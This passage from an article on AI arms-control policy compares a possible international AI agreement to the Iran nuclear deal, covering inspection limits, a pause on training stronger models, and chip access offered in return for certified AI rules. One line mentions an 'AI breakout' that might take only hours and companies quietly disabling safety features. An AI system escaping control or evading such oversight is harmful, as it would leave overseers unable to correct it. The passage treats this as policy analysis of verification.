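Inspectors would be unable to verify some facts, which Brundage calls the "last mile" problem. In Iran, they could track uranium but could not establish whether the country's leaders had decided to build a bomb, and American and Israeli officials reportedly disagreed about it. He thinks inspectors could monitor the ten largest data centres but would struggle to monitor the top thousand, or to detect that a company had quietly switched off a safety feature. He adds that an AI breakout might take months, or in some cases only hours. An agreement would therefore need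 a wide safety margin, as in the JCPOA, which capped Iran's uranium enrichment far below weapons grade.

A modest demand would also be easier to accept. Iran never agreed to give up enrichment, but it did agree to reduce it. The closest AI equivalent would let countries keep running their existing models and selling the results, but require them to stop training stronger ones. Their hospitals and companies would keep the AI they already used, and their leaders could resume training if the agreement collapsed.

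### Relief worth having

Iran limited its centrifuges in return for oil sales, and Belfield suggests offering countries advanced chips in return for regulating AI. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange, in which countries accept inspections and get help with civilian nuclear power.

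Access to chips would be a large reward. CFR calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. But chips are also what the sanctions are meant to withhold. Iran's oil sales did not bring it more centrifuges, whereas a country that receives chips can train AI on them even if it breaks the agreement. To limit that risk, the supplier could put the chips in inspected data centres or rent them out from abroad. The target would then worry about being cut off suddenly, with good reason after the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

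Compliance would be easier to reverse than it was for Iran, which could not readily get back the uranium it had sent to Russia. A country that leaves its chips idle can switch them on again as soon as the other side breaks its word. That should make leaders more willing to sign, but it also makes inspection more important, because a country that wanted to cheat could restart just as quickly.

The reward will also lose value, because Chinese factories are expected to make far more AI memory by 2028, and each new production line reduces what China would give up for imports. The United States needs a different reward, since no coalition is withholding chips from it. It could gain a reliable supply of rare earths and, more importantly, China's promise to stop at the same point. Neither would be worth much to Washington unless its inspectors could see inside Chinese data centres, and Beijing would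 ask for the same access to data centres in Tennessee and Texas.
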